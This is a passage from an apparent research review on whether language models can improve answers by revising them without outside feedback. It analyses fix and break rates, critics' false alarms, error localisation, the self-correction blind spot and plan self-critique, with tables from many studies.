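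Adding text to the prompt can change how often revision breaks a correct answer. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 of its own programs, all of which already passed their tests. Revision broke 28 of them when the prompt contained only the task and the program, and 100 when it also included material written by a second model, Mistral. The experiment used only working programs, so it doesn't show whether the same material would have repaired broken ones.

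### How well do the predictions match measured scores?

Yang and colleagues tested the formula on eight models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-4 Turbo, and eight datasets, including GSM8K, CommonSenseQA and HotpotQA. They ran only some of the 64 combinations to save money. In each, they asked the same question again for five rounds, without requesting a critique, and took five samples per question. They computed the starting accuracy and both rates from a single round and plotted the predicted curve next to the measured one.

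The curves lie close together, and the measured scores approach the predicted limit without passing it. But Yang and colleagues show the fit only in graphs and don't report an average error, so it is hard to judge how close the fit is. In their strongest test, which concerns the limit itself, they planted first answers so that Llama3-8B-Instruct began at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% accuracy, and it ended at the same level every time. Even when all the first answers were correct, the loop made some of them wrong until accuracy fell to its usual level.

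They conclude that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", because the limits they measured were not very high. That conclusion is too strong, since the theory shows only that a limit exists and that its value depends on the two rates. DeepSeek's rates on satisfiability put the limit near 99% without outside feedback.

Reitich gives numerical errors for a different operation. In the main experiment, one model solves an arithmetic problem, then solves it again after reading a second model's worked solution. This involves no critique, but the accounting is the same. A program generated three sets of 500 problems with five levels of nesting, and Reitich used the rates from two sets to predict accuracy on the third.

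When Mistral read Llama 3.2's solutions, one pair of rates for all the problems predicted overall accuracy to within 0.8 points on average. The prediction depended on the new problems having the same mix of levels as the old ones. When all the new problems came from a single level, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8 points.

Reitich also checked whether rates from successive steps combine, as the formula for repeated rounds requires. Mistral answered, then answered again given Llama's solution. A third model, Qwen 2.5, then checked the result and replaced it if it judged it wrong. In one of the three sets, combining the pooled rates overestimated final accuracy by 12.1 points on pairs of linear equations and by 10.7 on the most complicated arithmetic. Using separate rates for each type of problem cut those errors to 1.7 and 6.2 points.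 Combining two different steps is a harder test than repeating the same prompt, but the result suggests that forecasts over many rounds may be unreliable when they rely on one average rate.

GSM8K questions have no difficulty labels, and Reitich found no good substitute. In a test where one model chose between two answers from another model, neither question length nor sentence count separated the rates clearly enough to be reliable.

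### Lowering the break rate

Liu and Meng independently derived the same condition, and their rule is to keep iterating only when the ratio of error correction to error introduction exceeds $p/(1-p)$. They tested it on seven models with GSM8K, MATH and StrategyQA. Only three models avoided a loss. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini stayed level. GPT-5 was among the four that lost accuracy. A break rate below 0.5% separated the models that held steady from those that declined.

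The 0.5% figure makes sense for models that already answer most questions correctly, but it shouldn't be applied to other tasks. At 95% accuracy, even a 0.5% break rate requires a fix rate above 9.5% for revision to raise accuracy. A less accurate model can improve despite a much higher break rate. In the data of Stav and colleagues, DeepSeek V3.1 broke 8% of its right answers on the multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, but its accuracy still rose from 39.0% to 42.75% because it had so few right answers to begin with.

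Liu and Meng then tried to change the break rate directly by prompting the model to verify its answer before revising it. GPT-4o-mini's break rate fell from 2% to zero, and its 6.2-point loss in accuracy became a 0.2-point gain. A 2% break rate can lower accuracy by at most two points in one round, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds. The prompt made almost no difference for models whose break rates were already below the 0.5% threshold.

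This is better evidence than a comparison between models, because only the prompt changed. With the new prompt, revision broke no correct answers, so it couldn't lower accuracy, but the gain of only 0.2 points means that it fixed almost no wrong answers. Liu and Meng think that raising the fix rate probably takes training. The new prompt may not help every model, since a similar change of wording made hardly any difference to GPT-3.5 in Huang and colleagues' tests.

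### Measuring the rates before using a loop

A developer can't compute either rate on live questions without the correct answers, but can estimate both from a sample of questions with known answers. The developer runs one round of the loop on the sample, counts the fixes and breaks to estimate $f$ and $b$, and compares $f/b$ with $p/(1-p)$. If $f/b$ is smaller, the developer should use no rounds of revision.

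Reitich tried this rule in the experiment where Llama 3.2 read Mistral's solutions. Rates from two sets of problems predicted that the extra step would lower accuracy at every level of the third set, so following the rule meant keeping all the first answers. They were 84.9% correct on average, and applying the extra step everywhere would have lowered that to 64.9%. This was an easy case for the rule because the step did so much harm.

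When the margin is narrow, a developer needs a large sample, especially for a strong model. Suppose a model gets 180 of 200 sample questions right, and a round of revision fixes six of the 20 errors and breaks four of the 180 right answers. The ratio of the fix rate to the break rate is 13.5, which is above the threshold of nine, so the developer should go ahead under the rule. But only ten answers changed, and the six-to-four split could easily be luck. The fix rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. To observe even 100 errors from a model that is 95% accurate, the developer would need about 2,000 questions.

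Good stopping decisions don't always require a precise estimate. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop* (2026), which studies loops with an unreliable checker, finds that they depend more on how well the checker tells valid answers from invalid ones, and on how far the case is from the decision boundary, than on the size of the estimation error. On a deliberately difficult version of GSM8K, the paper's stopping rule averaged 0.72 repair rounds and scored 60.6 points higher than a loop that always ran five.

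The counts can also be wrong because benchmark software sometimes fails to find the final answer in the model's text. If the first response gives the right number in a format the software can't read, and the revision gives the same number in a readable one, the software records a fix. In the reverse case, it records a break. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) finds that such formatting changes account for most of the apparent self-correction in models of up to 12 billion parameters. The developer should therefore count unreadable answers separately, both before and after the round.

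The sample also has to resemble the questions the loop will face, in both difficulty and subject, and the developer needs to measure again after changing the model or rewording the prompt. If the loop will run for more than one round, it is safer to measure each round on the sample than to extrapolate from the first. Where the constant-rate formula holds, the developer can use it to set the iteration cap. DeepSeek's first round on satisfiability gained 14.1 points, and the formula predicts gains of about 4.4, 1.4 and 0.4 points for the next three, so the developer can judge whether each gain justifies another round.

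## Why do models misjudge their own answers?

To correct a wrong answer, a model normally has to notice that something is wrong, find the error and repair it. Failure at any of these steps lowers the fix rate. A right answer is mostly at risk when the critic wrongly objects to it.

In a loop that revises only the answers its critic objects to, each rate is a product of two others. Suppose the critic objects to a share $d$ of the wrong answers and a share $a$ of the right ones. If the revision repairs a share $r$ of the wrong answers it receives and spoils a share $s$ of the right ones, then

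$$f = d\,r, \qquad b = a\,s .$$

*LEDGE* (2026) measured both parts of the break rate for a system that corrects its own generated images. The critic objected to 65 of 888 correct images (7.3%), and editing spoiled 23 of those 65 (35%), so the break rate was 2.6%. Most work on reasoning reports only $f$ and $b$, so readers can't tell whether failures come from the critic or the revision.

### Finding errors and repairing them

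Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding errors and correcting them separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or matching brackets. People without special expertise marked the first wrong step in four of the five sets and agreed with each other almost perfectly. Language models did much worse. GPT-4, the best of the five tested, picked the right step, or correctly replied that there was none, in 52.87% of cases.

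They then gave PaLM 2 the location of the first error. Software removed that step and everything after it, and the model wrote a different step and continued. As a control, they also restarted solutions from a random step.

| Task | Fix rate, true location | Fix rate, random location | Break rate, true location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
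| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| Bracket matching | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Giving the model the true location of the mistake raised the fix rate by a factor of 1.7 to 3.5, and Tyen and colleagues concluded that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck. It is clearly a bottleneck, but most wrong answers on every task stayed wrong even with the location supplied. The procedure also tested only a limited kind of repair, because the model could try again from the correct steps before the mistake without understanding what was wrong.

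The experiment also suggests why more thorough checking can backfire. When the models examined each step separately, they wrongly objected to sound solutions more often than when they judged the whole solution at once. Tyen and colleagues think every extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. If a check wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, and its errors are independent, a flawless twelve-step solution passes only 54% of the time ($0.95^{12}$).

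### Telling the model what to fix

Newer models seem to have the same difficulty on a wider range of tasks. *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 grades it as meeting all of them. The 34 models tested each gave a first answer and could then revise it up to four times.

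In self-refinement, the model revised its answer without feedback and could decide to stop. In guided refinement, it received the criteria its last answer had failed. For two models, Lee and colleagues also tried an intermediate condition in which the model received the whole checklist.

| Model | First answer | Self-refinement | Whole checklist shown | Failed criteria shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
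| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 75.8% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | – | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | – | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | – | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | – | 30.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best self-refinement score, 31.3%, and most of that came from its first answer. Over five turns, changes in score ranged from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 2.6. When the prompt listed the criteria an answer had failed, most of the large models eventually met nearly all of them. When Lee and colleagues revealed only half of the criteria, the models addressed those and made little progress on the rest.

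Lee and colleagues infer that models can refine an answer but can't identify what needs fixing. That may well be true, but the design can't fully establish it. They wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, with help from language models, so a criterion can contain part of the solution. For example, a criterion that specifies the value the answer should reach shows the model where to look and what to write. In an essay, a criterion may require a point the question didn't request, and a model that omits it hasn't necessarily misjudged its own reasoning. A cleaner test would put the checklist in the first prompt, then measure whether the model can identify which criteria it missed.

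### Finding the first wrong step

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* describes Thought-ICS, a loop that makes errors easier to locate. The model writes its solution one complete step at a time. If a judge rejects the answer, the model names the first wrong step. The software then returns to the step before it and has the model continue from there. The tests covered eight open models and six benchmarks in mathematics, science and common sense.

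When answers were checked against the answer key, accuracy rose by 20–40% over ordinary chain-of-thought answers. Part of the gain came from writing in separate steps, before any correction, and part must have come from repeated attempts, since the loop stops at the first right answer. More informatively, the models went back far enough to remove the first error in 60–80% of cases, compared with 30–45% when they had to quote the faulty passage from an ordinary chain of thought. Restarting from an error-free beginning was two to four times as likely to produce a right answer.

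The error locations in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* are less certain, because three other models supplied them and all three agreed on only 51% of the solutions. Easier problems may also explain part of the two-to-four-fold difference, since a model is better at both locating an error and solving the rest of the problem when the problem is easy. Tyen and colleagues' random restarts control for this better, because the comparison uses the same solutions.

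When the model judged its own answers without the answer key, the loop made 10.9% of right answers wrong and corrected only 6.2% of wrong ones. The model's judgments were better than chance, since it rejected 68.3% of wrong answers and 33.1% of right ones. But if a model got 75 out of 100 answers right, judging at these rates would reject about 17 wrong answers and 25 right ones, so most of the answers sent for revision would already be right.

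Changing how strict the judge was didn't solve this. Requiring all nine judgements of an answer to be negative cut the false alarm rate to 5.4%, but the judge then caught only 34.7% of wrong answers. The loop still broke more answers than it fixed (6.0% against 3.5%). It made a net gain only after the researchers added a safeguard that restored the first answer whenever the judge never accepted an answer or the model couldn't find the error the judge had reported.

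### Repair without noticing

One set of results does not fit the sequence of noticing, locating and repairing an error. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three older models 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and tested each ability on the answers they got wrong. GPT-3.5 recognised 137 of its 168 wrong answers as wrong but corrected only 45. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 15 of its 148 but corrected 43.

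Haiku could correct answers it hadn't recognised as wrong, because the correction prompt had it work through the problem again. An improved answer therefore isn't proof that self-criticism worked.

Li also gave each model its own guess at the faulty step. The share of errors corrected fell from 26.8% to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and from 29.1% to 12.8% for Haiku. It rose for DeepSeek, from five of 30 to eight, although Li reports in the abstract that hints hurt all the models. The guesses may have pointed to the wrong step, so the result is consistent with Tyen and colleagues' finding that telling models the true location of an error helps.

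Li tested error recognition only on wrong answers. A model that rejected every answer would have scored 100%, so GPT-3.5's 81.5% could reflect good judgement or just a tendency to reject answers whether or not they are right.

### Gaps that the critic shares

One explanation for false approval is the circularity that Tayal and colleagues describe. A model that believes a false theorem will probably accept a proof that uses it.

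*ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes a system of language models for open mathematical problems, includes an apparent example. A critic approved a proof, but human referees rejected it because it relied on a technical claim that the cited works didn't prove. When GPT-5.5 Pro was later given the same proof, it partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. After it was shown a human solution, it identified the missing part as substantial.

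Missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation, though. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models had trouble locating the mistake in a student's solution even with a correct solution in the prompt. In another case from *ProofCouncil*, a critic given the earlier exchanges accepted versions of an incomplete proof in seven rounds, while a critic without that history rejected every version.

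The history may have led the critic to accept the author's framing of the problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) looked at critics reviewing a separate proposer's answers to visual puzzles and programming problems. The critics endorsed wrong answers more often than they invented objections to right ones. In 85–100% of the reviews that endorsed a wrong answer, the critic had adopted the proposer's framing without checking it. This can happen to anyone who reads a plausible argument before working on the problem, whoever wrote it.

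### Requests that invite objections

A false alarm may have more to do with the request than with the answer. RCI's critique prompt is leading, which may have contributed to the accuracy drops that Huang and colleagues measured. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), the question "Are you sure?" caused GPT-5.2 to abandon four of its 20 correct answers, while more compliant models abandoned none of their 20.

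How easily a critic finds fault also depends on what it is judging. In *MARQ* (2026), models assessed engineering requirements that were sound. Claude Opus 5's median false alarm rate was 44% when it judged whether a requirement was unambiguous and zero when it judged whether it was correct. A critic that tries hard enough can find ambiguity in almost any sentence, but it has less room to invent errors of correctness. If this carries over to reasoning problems, a critic should do less harm when it checks a calculation than when it looks for problems in general.

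Models that aren't asked for criticism can be too agreeable instead. *RPCBench* (2026) gave 11 models requests for recommendations, some of which rested on a false premise. The models wrongly objected to only 0.55% of the sound requests, but they missed about half of the flawed ones. So the prompt can make a model either too critical or too agreeable, and a useful critic has to object to wrong answers without also objecting to more of the right ones.

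### The same error under another name

Models may also treat their own text differently from somebody else's. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. A model would typically correct a user who claimed that 1 + 1 = 3, but if its own reply began with the same claim, it might stop there without correcting it.

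Tsui calls the difference the "self-correction blind spot" and defines it as

$$1 - \frac{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})} .$$

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its recovery rate when an error is its own rather than a user's. For example, a model that recovers from 60% of a user's errors and 20% of its own has a blind spot of 67%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, so the models evidently already had the knowledge to correct many of these errors.

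However, the 64.5% applies to planted errors, many of which were easy. Tsui also took errors that models had made themselves and failed to correct, and presented them as the user's. The models then caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. Tsui rightly calls this a lower bound on the errors that a model could have caught.

Tsui's test also differs from a critique-and-revise loop, which includes an explicit request to check the reply. In the test, the model continues its own reply without being asked to check it.

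### The role-relabelling experiment

Chen, Su and colleagues added such a request in *The Self-Correction Illusion* (June 2026). They planted a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning. They either left it there or repeated it word for word as a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in the system's memory. In every condition, they gave the model the same instruction to audit its reasoning. The score was the share of cases in which the model explicitly identified the statement as wrong.

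On arithmetic, Qwen2.5-72B did so in 16.7% of cases when the error appeared only in its own reasoning, 43.3% when a user repeated it and 70.0% when it came from memory. For Llama 3.3 70B, the corresponding rates were zero, 60.0% and 86.7%. At least one of the new labels produced a significant gain in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, and in 9 after correcting for multiple comparisons.

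Because repeating the statement could show the model where the error is, Chen and colleagues tried repeating it inside the model's own reasoning. This raised Qwen's score only to 23.3%. General warnings didn't help much either. Qwen never identified the error when told that its intermediate arithmetic might be wrong.

Much of the effect seems to come from the word "memory", which suggests a record that somebody should check, and not from the system role alone. Plain brackets around the repeated statement raised Qwen's score to 33.3%, and a system message with a meaningless tag in place of "memory" did no better, at 30.0%.

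The experiment also has narrower limits than its title implies:

- Each combination used only 30 problems, so a single problem is worth 3.3 points.
- Chen and colleagues kept only problems on which the model had already failed to correct the planted error by itself. The gains therefore describe selected failures and don't show how often such failures occur in ordinary use.
- All the repeated statements were false. Nobody knows how often the models would have rejected true ones.
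- The researchers knew where the error was, which a working loop would first have to find out.

Relabelling helped the models report an error, which is useful to someone who reads the critique, but it didn't significantly improve their final answers. With the error left in its own reasoning, Qwen ended with the right answer in 76.7% of cases, and the memory label raised this to 80.0%. Llama's figure fell from 70.0% to 56.7%, a drop that could be chance. The models had often recalculated the right value without mentioning the wrong one.

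### One blind spot or several?

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, argue that the blind spot has a single mathematical cause, but their theory gives no reason to believe this. In the theory, the blind spot exists exactly when $\rho$, which describes how a disturbance grows as the model generates text, is at least 1. They state that a word such as "Wait" overcomes the blind spot if its effect is larger than $(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$, but their proof derives the opposite condition, that the effect must be smaller. The stated condition doesn't make sense either, because the threshold is zero or negative whenever $\rho \ge 1$, so any word with an effect would work.

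Tsui's experiments suggest that the blind spot has at least two causes. In two small models, Tsui found a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes the model's text from the user's. Shifting this activity towards the "user" side led the models to correct more of their own errors. Adding "Wait" also led to more corrections but hardly moved the activity in that direction, so the two interventions seem to work differently. Shared gaps in knowledge and inherited framing also contribute, so "blind spot" seems to describe a symptom with several causes.

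The explanations do make different predictions, so an experiment could separate them.

| Explanation | What to change | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| The critic lacks knowledge | Supply the missing fact | It catches more wrong answers, whoever the apparent author is |
| The request invites objections | Ask neutrally whether the answer is right | It objects less to right answers |
| The model treats its own text differently | Attribute the same text to someone else | It tells right answers from wrong ones more reliably |
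| The critic inherits the author's framing | Hide the earlier reasoning | It approves fewer wrong answers, whoever wrote them |

Such an experiment would need errors that the models made themselves, since planted errors exaggerate the effect of attribution. It would also need correct answers in every condition, to show whether a new label had only made the critic more likely to object to right and wrong answers equally.

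## On which problems does revision without outside feedback help?

Revision without outside feedback has worked best on problems where a model can check an answer piece by piece against rules in the question, such as logic formulas and block-stacking plans. It has helped little on commonsense questions and has made predictions of film ratings worse. A common explanation is that revision helps when checking an answer is easier than finding one. This fits many of the results, but not some important ones.

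Boolean satisfiability is the clearest example of a problem whose solutions are easier to check than to find. The task is to make each variable true or false so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause is a statement such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Twenty variables allow more than a million combinations ($2^{20}$), and no known method always avoids a long search. To check a proposed combination, the model only has to find one true item in each clause.

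### One revision on six benchmarks

Stav and colleagues tested five models on six benchmarks: satisfiability, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, three word games, and the multiple-choice text questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields. Each model revised its answer once, at temperature 0. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after revision.

| Benchmark | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
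|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | 34.6 → 65.0 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 60.7 → 82.9 | 97.0 → 100 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard, open answers | 17.0 → 25.7 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard, multiple choice | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

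The last column combines scores from two models because Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview partway through the study. The Humanity's Last Exam scores come from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

All five models improved significantly on satisfiability problems. Mistral Large corrected 76 of its 153 wrong answers and changed five of its 81 right answers to wrong ones. Its score fell slightly on the multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, where only DeepSeek and Flash Lite improved significantly.

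The gains on Humanity's Last Exam are less impressive than they look. Apart from Gemini, the models changed between 52% and 77% of their right answers to wrong ones. Their scores still rose because they had so few right answers to lose. These models started between 9.5% and 16.5%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options, so they could gain just by changing their answers.

Gemini Pro gained little from revision on any task. Stav and colleagues suggest that a strong model has less room to improve, or that it already corrects itself while it reasons. Having less room to improve seems to explain much of the difference between Gemini Pro and Flash Lite, because revision reduced their errors by similar proportions on both parts of BIG-Bench Extra Hard (about 7% for Gemini Pro and 8–10% for Flash Lite).

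Revision had mixed results in the word games. In Wordle, where each guess has to fit the clues from earlier guesses, Flash Lite's score rose from 0.088 to 0.275 on a scale from zero to one. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Haiku changed its clue in 98.7% of turns, and its score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. Stav and colleagues treat such a high revision rate as a warning sign, but Flash Lite changed 85% of its clues and its score rose.

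The satisfiability experiment has a design weakness because its two prompts gave different instructions. The first asked the model to analyse the formula and find values that satisfy every clause, while the revision prompt told it to act as a strict verifier and check the clauses one by one. Stav and colleagues made sure that the revision prompt added no information about the problem, but it did add a procedure. A first prompt with the same instruction might have produced some of the gain, as happened when Huang and colleagues rewrote the first prompt for CommonGen-Hard.

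### Ratings of how easy a task is to check

BIG-Bench Extra Hard has 23 tasks, so Stav and colleagues could test whether the easily checked ones gained more. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate each task from 1 to 100 for how easy its answers are to verify and how much reasoning it requires. The rank correlation with the average gain across the five models was 0.65 for verifiability and 0.54 for reasoning.

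With only 23 tasks, both figures are imprecise. The true correlation with verifiability could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.85. For individual models, the measured correlation ranged from 0.13 (Gemini 3 Pro) to 0.68 (Haiku). The two judges agreed closely, but both are language models and may share misconceptions about what is easy to check.

A correlation with verifiability also doesn't test whether the gap between checking and solving matters. Splitting both ratings at 50 comes closer to that question. These are the average gains in percentage points:

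| | Easier to check | Harder to check |
|---|---|---|
| More reasoning | +7.0 (8 tasks) | +5.0 (7 tasks) |
| Less reasoning | +6.3 (3 tasks) | −1.8 (5 tasks) |

Tasks that need a lot of reasoning but are easy to check gain the most, but their lead is small. If the gap were what mattered, it should be far larger. Only the group that rates low on both reasoning and ease of checking lost accuracy on average. This group includes recommending films, recognising sarcasm and answering questions about sport. Among the other 18 tasks, only the one on geometric shapes lost accuracy (2.1 points), although it rates high on reasoning.

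Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives where and owns what, gained the most (16.2 points) despite a verifiability rating of only 36. Perhaps the judges were thinking of the short final answer, which is hard to check on its own, whereas the model could check its whole arrangement against the clues. Bracket matching had the highest verifiability rating, 83, but gained only 3.1 points.

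### Checking a plan move by move

In the Google DeepMind study *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) obtained some of the largest gains for a model that judges its own work. Most of their experiments used an October 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model writes a plan, then critiques it in a separate call. If the model approves the plan, the loop ends. Otherwise the plan and critique go into the next planning prompt, for up to ten revisions.

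The critic follows a fixed procedure. For each action in the plan, it looks up the action's preconditions, checks whether they hold, and writes out the resulting state. It then gives one of three verdicts: the plan is correct, the plan is wrong, or the goal is not reached.

One of their examples starts with a tower of blocks, from top to bottom 5, 2, 1 and 4, and block 3 on the table. The goal is to have 3 on 2 and 2 on 5, with 1 still on 4. The first plan puts 3 on 2 and then tries to lift 2. The critic finds that 2 isn't clear at the ninth step. The second plan tries to remove 3 while 5 is on top of it. The third builds the new tower correctly, but then tries to pick up 1 with an action that works only for blocks on the table. The critic rejects both. It finally approves a plan that lifts 1 off 4 and puts it straight back, moves that are legal but unnecessary.

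A validator scores the final plans but gives the model no feedback during revision. Bohnet and colleagues also ran a version of the loop with the validator as the critic, to find out how well the model could do with perfect verdicts.

| Problems | First plan | Model as critic | Perfect validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
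| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Logistics, harder | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% |
| Mini-Grid, harder | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |

In Logistics, the task is to deliver packages by truck and plane, and in Mini-Grid it is to move a robot through rooms with keys. Taking a majority vote among five critiques of each plan raised the score on the smaller Blocksworld problems further, to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% possible with perfect verdicts.

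The loop's most common error was approving a wrong plan. It very rarely rejected a correct one, so the critic put few correct plans at risk, even over ten rounds. On the smaller Blocksworld problems, GPT-4o's accuracy also rose from 42.8% to 64.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68.0% to 89.5%, but Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, didn't improve.

Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with misleading names for the actions and conditions, so that lifting a block off another becomes "feast". Its plans are no harder for the validator to check than those for the ordinary version. But even with perfect verdicts and ten chances to revise, the model solved only 37.3% of the problems, because easy checking doesn't help a model that can't come up with a better plan.

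### What the critic's prompt contributes

Bohnet and colleagues then removed parts of the critic's prompt one after another, using 1,000 Blocksworld problems with three to seven blocks. The planning prompt stayed the same.

| Critic's instructions | First plan | Final plan | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of the puzzle, three-step procedure, check every action | 55.7% | 79.5% | 6.1 |
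| Three-step procedure, check every action | 56.0% | 74.4% | 5.8 |
| Check every action | 55.2% | 64.0% | 4.1 |
| Evaluate the plan carefully, with step-by-step reasoning | 56.1% | 57.5% | 3.4 |

With the general request in the last row, the loop barely helped, although it added almost 24 points in the first row with the same model, puzzle and stopping rule. The model also wrote fewer plans per problem (about 1.7 instead of three), so it must have rejected plans less often when the request was vaguer. Even if a task is easy to check in principle, revision depends on the model carrying out the check.

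This helps to explain why earlier studies of planning were pessimistic. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-Critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) found a modest improvement on Blocksworld, but the critic approved many wrong plans. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4. According to figures quoted by Bohnet and colleagues, self-critique raised its score on Blocksworld from 40% to 55%, while a perfect validator raised it to 87%. On the mystery version, self-critique lowered the score from 4% to zero.

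Even the earlier Blocksworld results weren't strictly negative, though they fell far short of what GPT-4 could do with reliable verdicts. Bohnet and colleagues reran the critique prompts from the 2024 study on Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example of a plan. On problems in ordinary English, the score rose only from 18.5% to 19.2%, but it rose from 20.3% to 29.7% when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. When they wrote the problems in a formal planning language, the score rose from 40.3% to 47.3% without the request for step-by-step reasoning and from 39.2% to 65.0% with it. The notation and the request both seem to matter, and the largest gain came when the formal language and step-by-step reasoning were combined.

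One reason to discount the gains is that the planning prompt told the model to give only the plan, so the critique was its first chance to reason in writing. A fairer baseline would have the model track the state of the blocks while it plans. The last row of the prompt experiment shows that free-form reasoning in the critique isn't enough, but it doesn't show how much the three-step procedure would have helped the first plan.

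### School maths, science and commonsense

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces CorrectBench, a benchmark for comparing correction methods on about 100 questions from each of several datasets. The datasets include GPQA, a set of very difficult four-option science questions. One of the methods is Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes questions to check its draft, answers them separately, and then revises. The scores below are averages over several models, from Llama 3.1 8B to DeepSeek-V3.

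| Method | GSM8K | MATH | CommonSenseQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 86.5 | 75.1 | 80.0 | 18.6 |
| Chain of thought | 92.0 | 72.6 | 78.0 | 16.5 |
| RCI | 87.0 | 74.9 | 76.3 | 20.0 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 92.2 | 79.3 | 78.5 | 37.4 |
| Self-Refine | 91.7 | 81.8 | 81.1 | 40.7 |
| Reflexion, without tools | 67.6 | 65.0 | 63.9 | 19.3 |

Tie and colleagues conclude that self-correction improves accuracy, especially on complex reasoning. But on GSM8K, a single chain-of-thought answer is as accurate as the best correction methods. RCI's first prompt in this benchmark already includes an instruction to reason step by step, so the chain-of-thought score of 92.0% is the fairer baseline, and RCI scores five points below it. On CommonSenseQA, no method gains much, and Reflexion loses 16 points.

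The large gains on GPQA are suspect. Random guessing would score 25%, but direct answers average 18.6%, and Qwen2.5-7B scores only 7.5%. Unreadable answers are a likely cause of scores this far below chance, and a second attempt may have fixed the format as often as the reasoning. The Self-Refine example in the paper also looks like a faulty run. The question is about the degree of a polynomial, but the printed attempt counts cars in a car park, apparently left over from a worked example in the prompt.

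The gains of four to seven points on MATH are more believable, and they fit the idea that a model can check algebra. But they are small enough that a better first prompt might account for them.

The same suspicion applies to one of the most striking gains in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions*, which tested one round of revision on 29 open models. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K. The same model scored 81.6% without any correction on CorrectBench's sample of GSM8K, so the 17.4% reflects a poor first attempt.

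Across that study's tests, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a short passage. It lowered accuracy in only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and nine of 26 on Corr2Cause, which asks what causes what, given a list of correlations. If the explanation is right, revision should help little on BoolQ, because the model checks its answer by rereading the passage, which is how it answered in the first place. However, the study's procedure varied between tests, so the three counts aren't a clean comparison of tasks.

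### Free answers and multiple choice

On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, all five models that Stav and colleagues tested improved on open-answer questions, but only some improved on multiple choice. The two parts contain different tasks, so the format may not be the cause. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, compared the two formats on the same questions. They used DisambiguationQA, which asks what the pronouns in a sentence refer to, and TinyTruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Six models, from the very small SmolLM2-1.7B to Gemini 2.0 Flash, revised their answers up to five times.

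Averaged over the six models, the scores before and after five revisions were:

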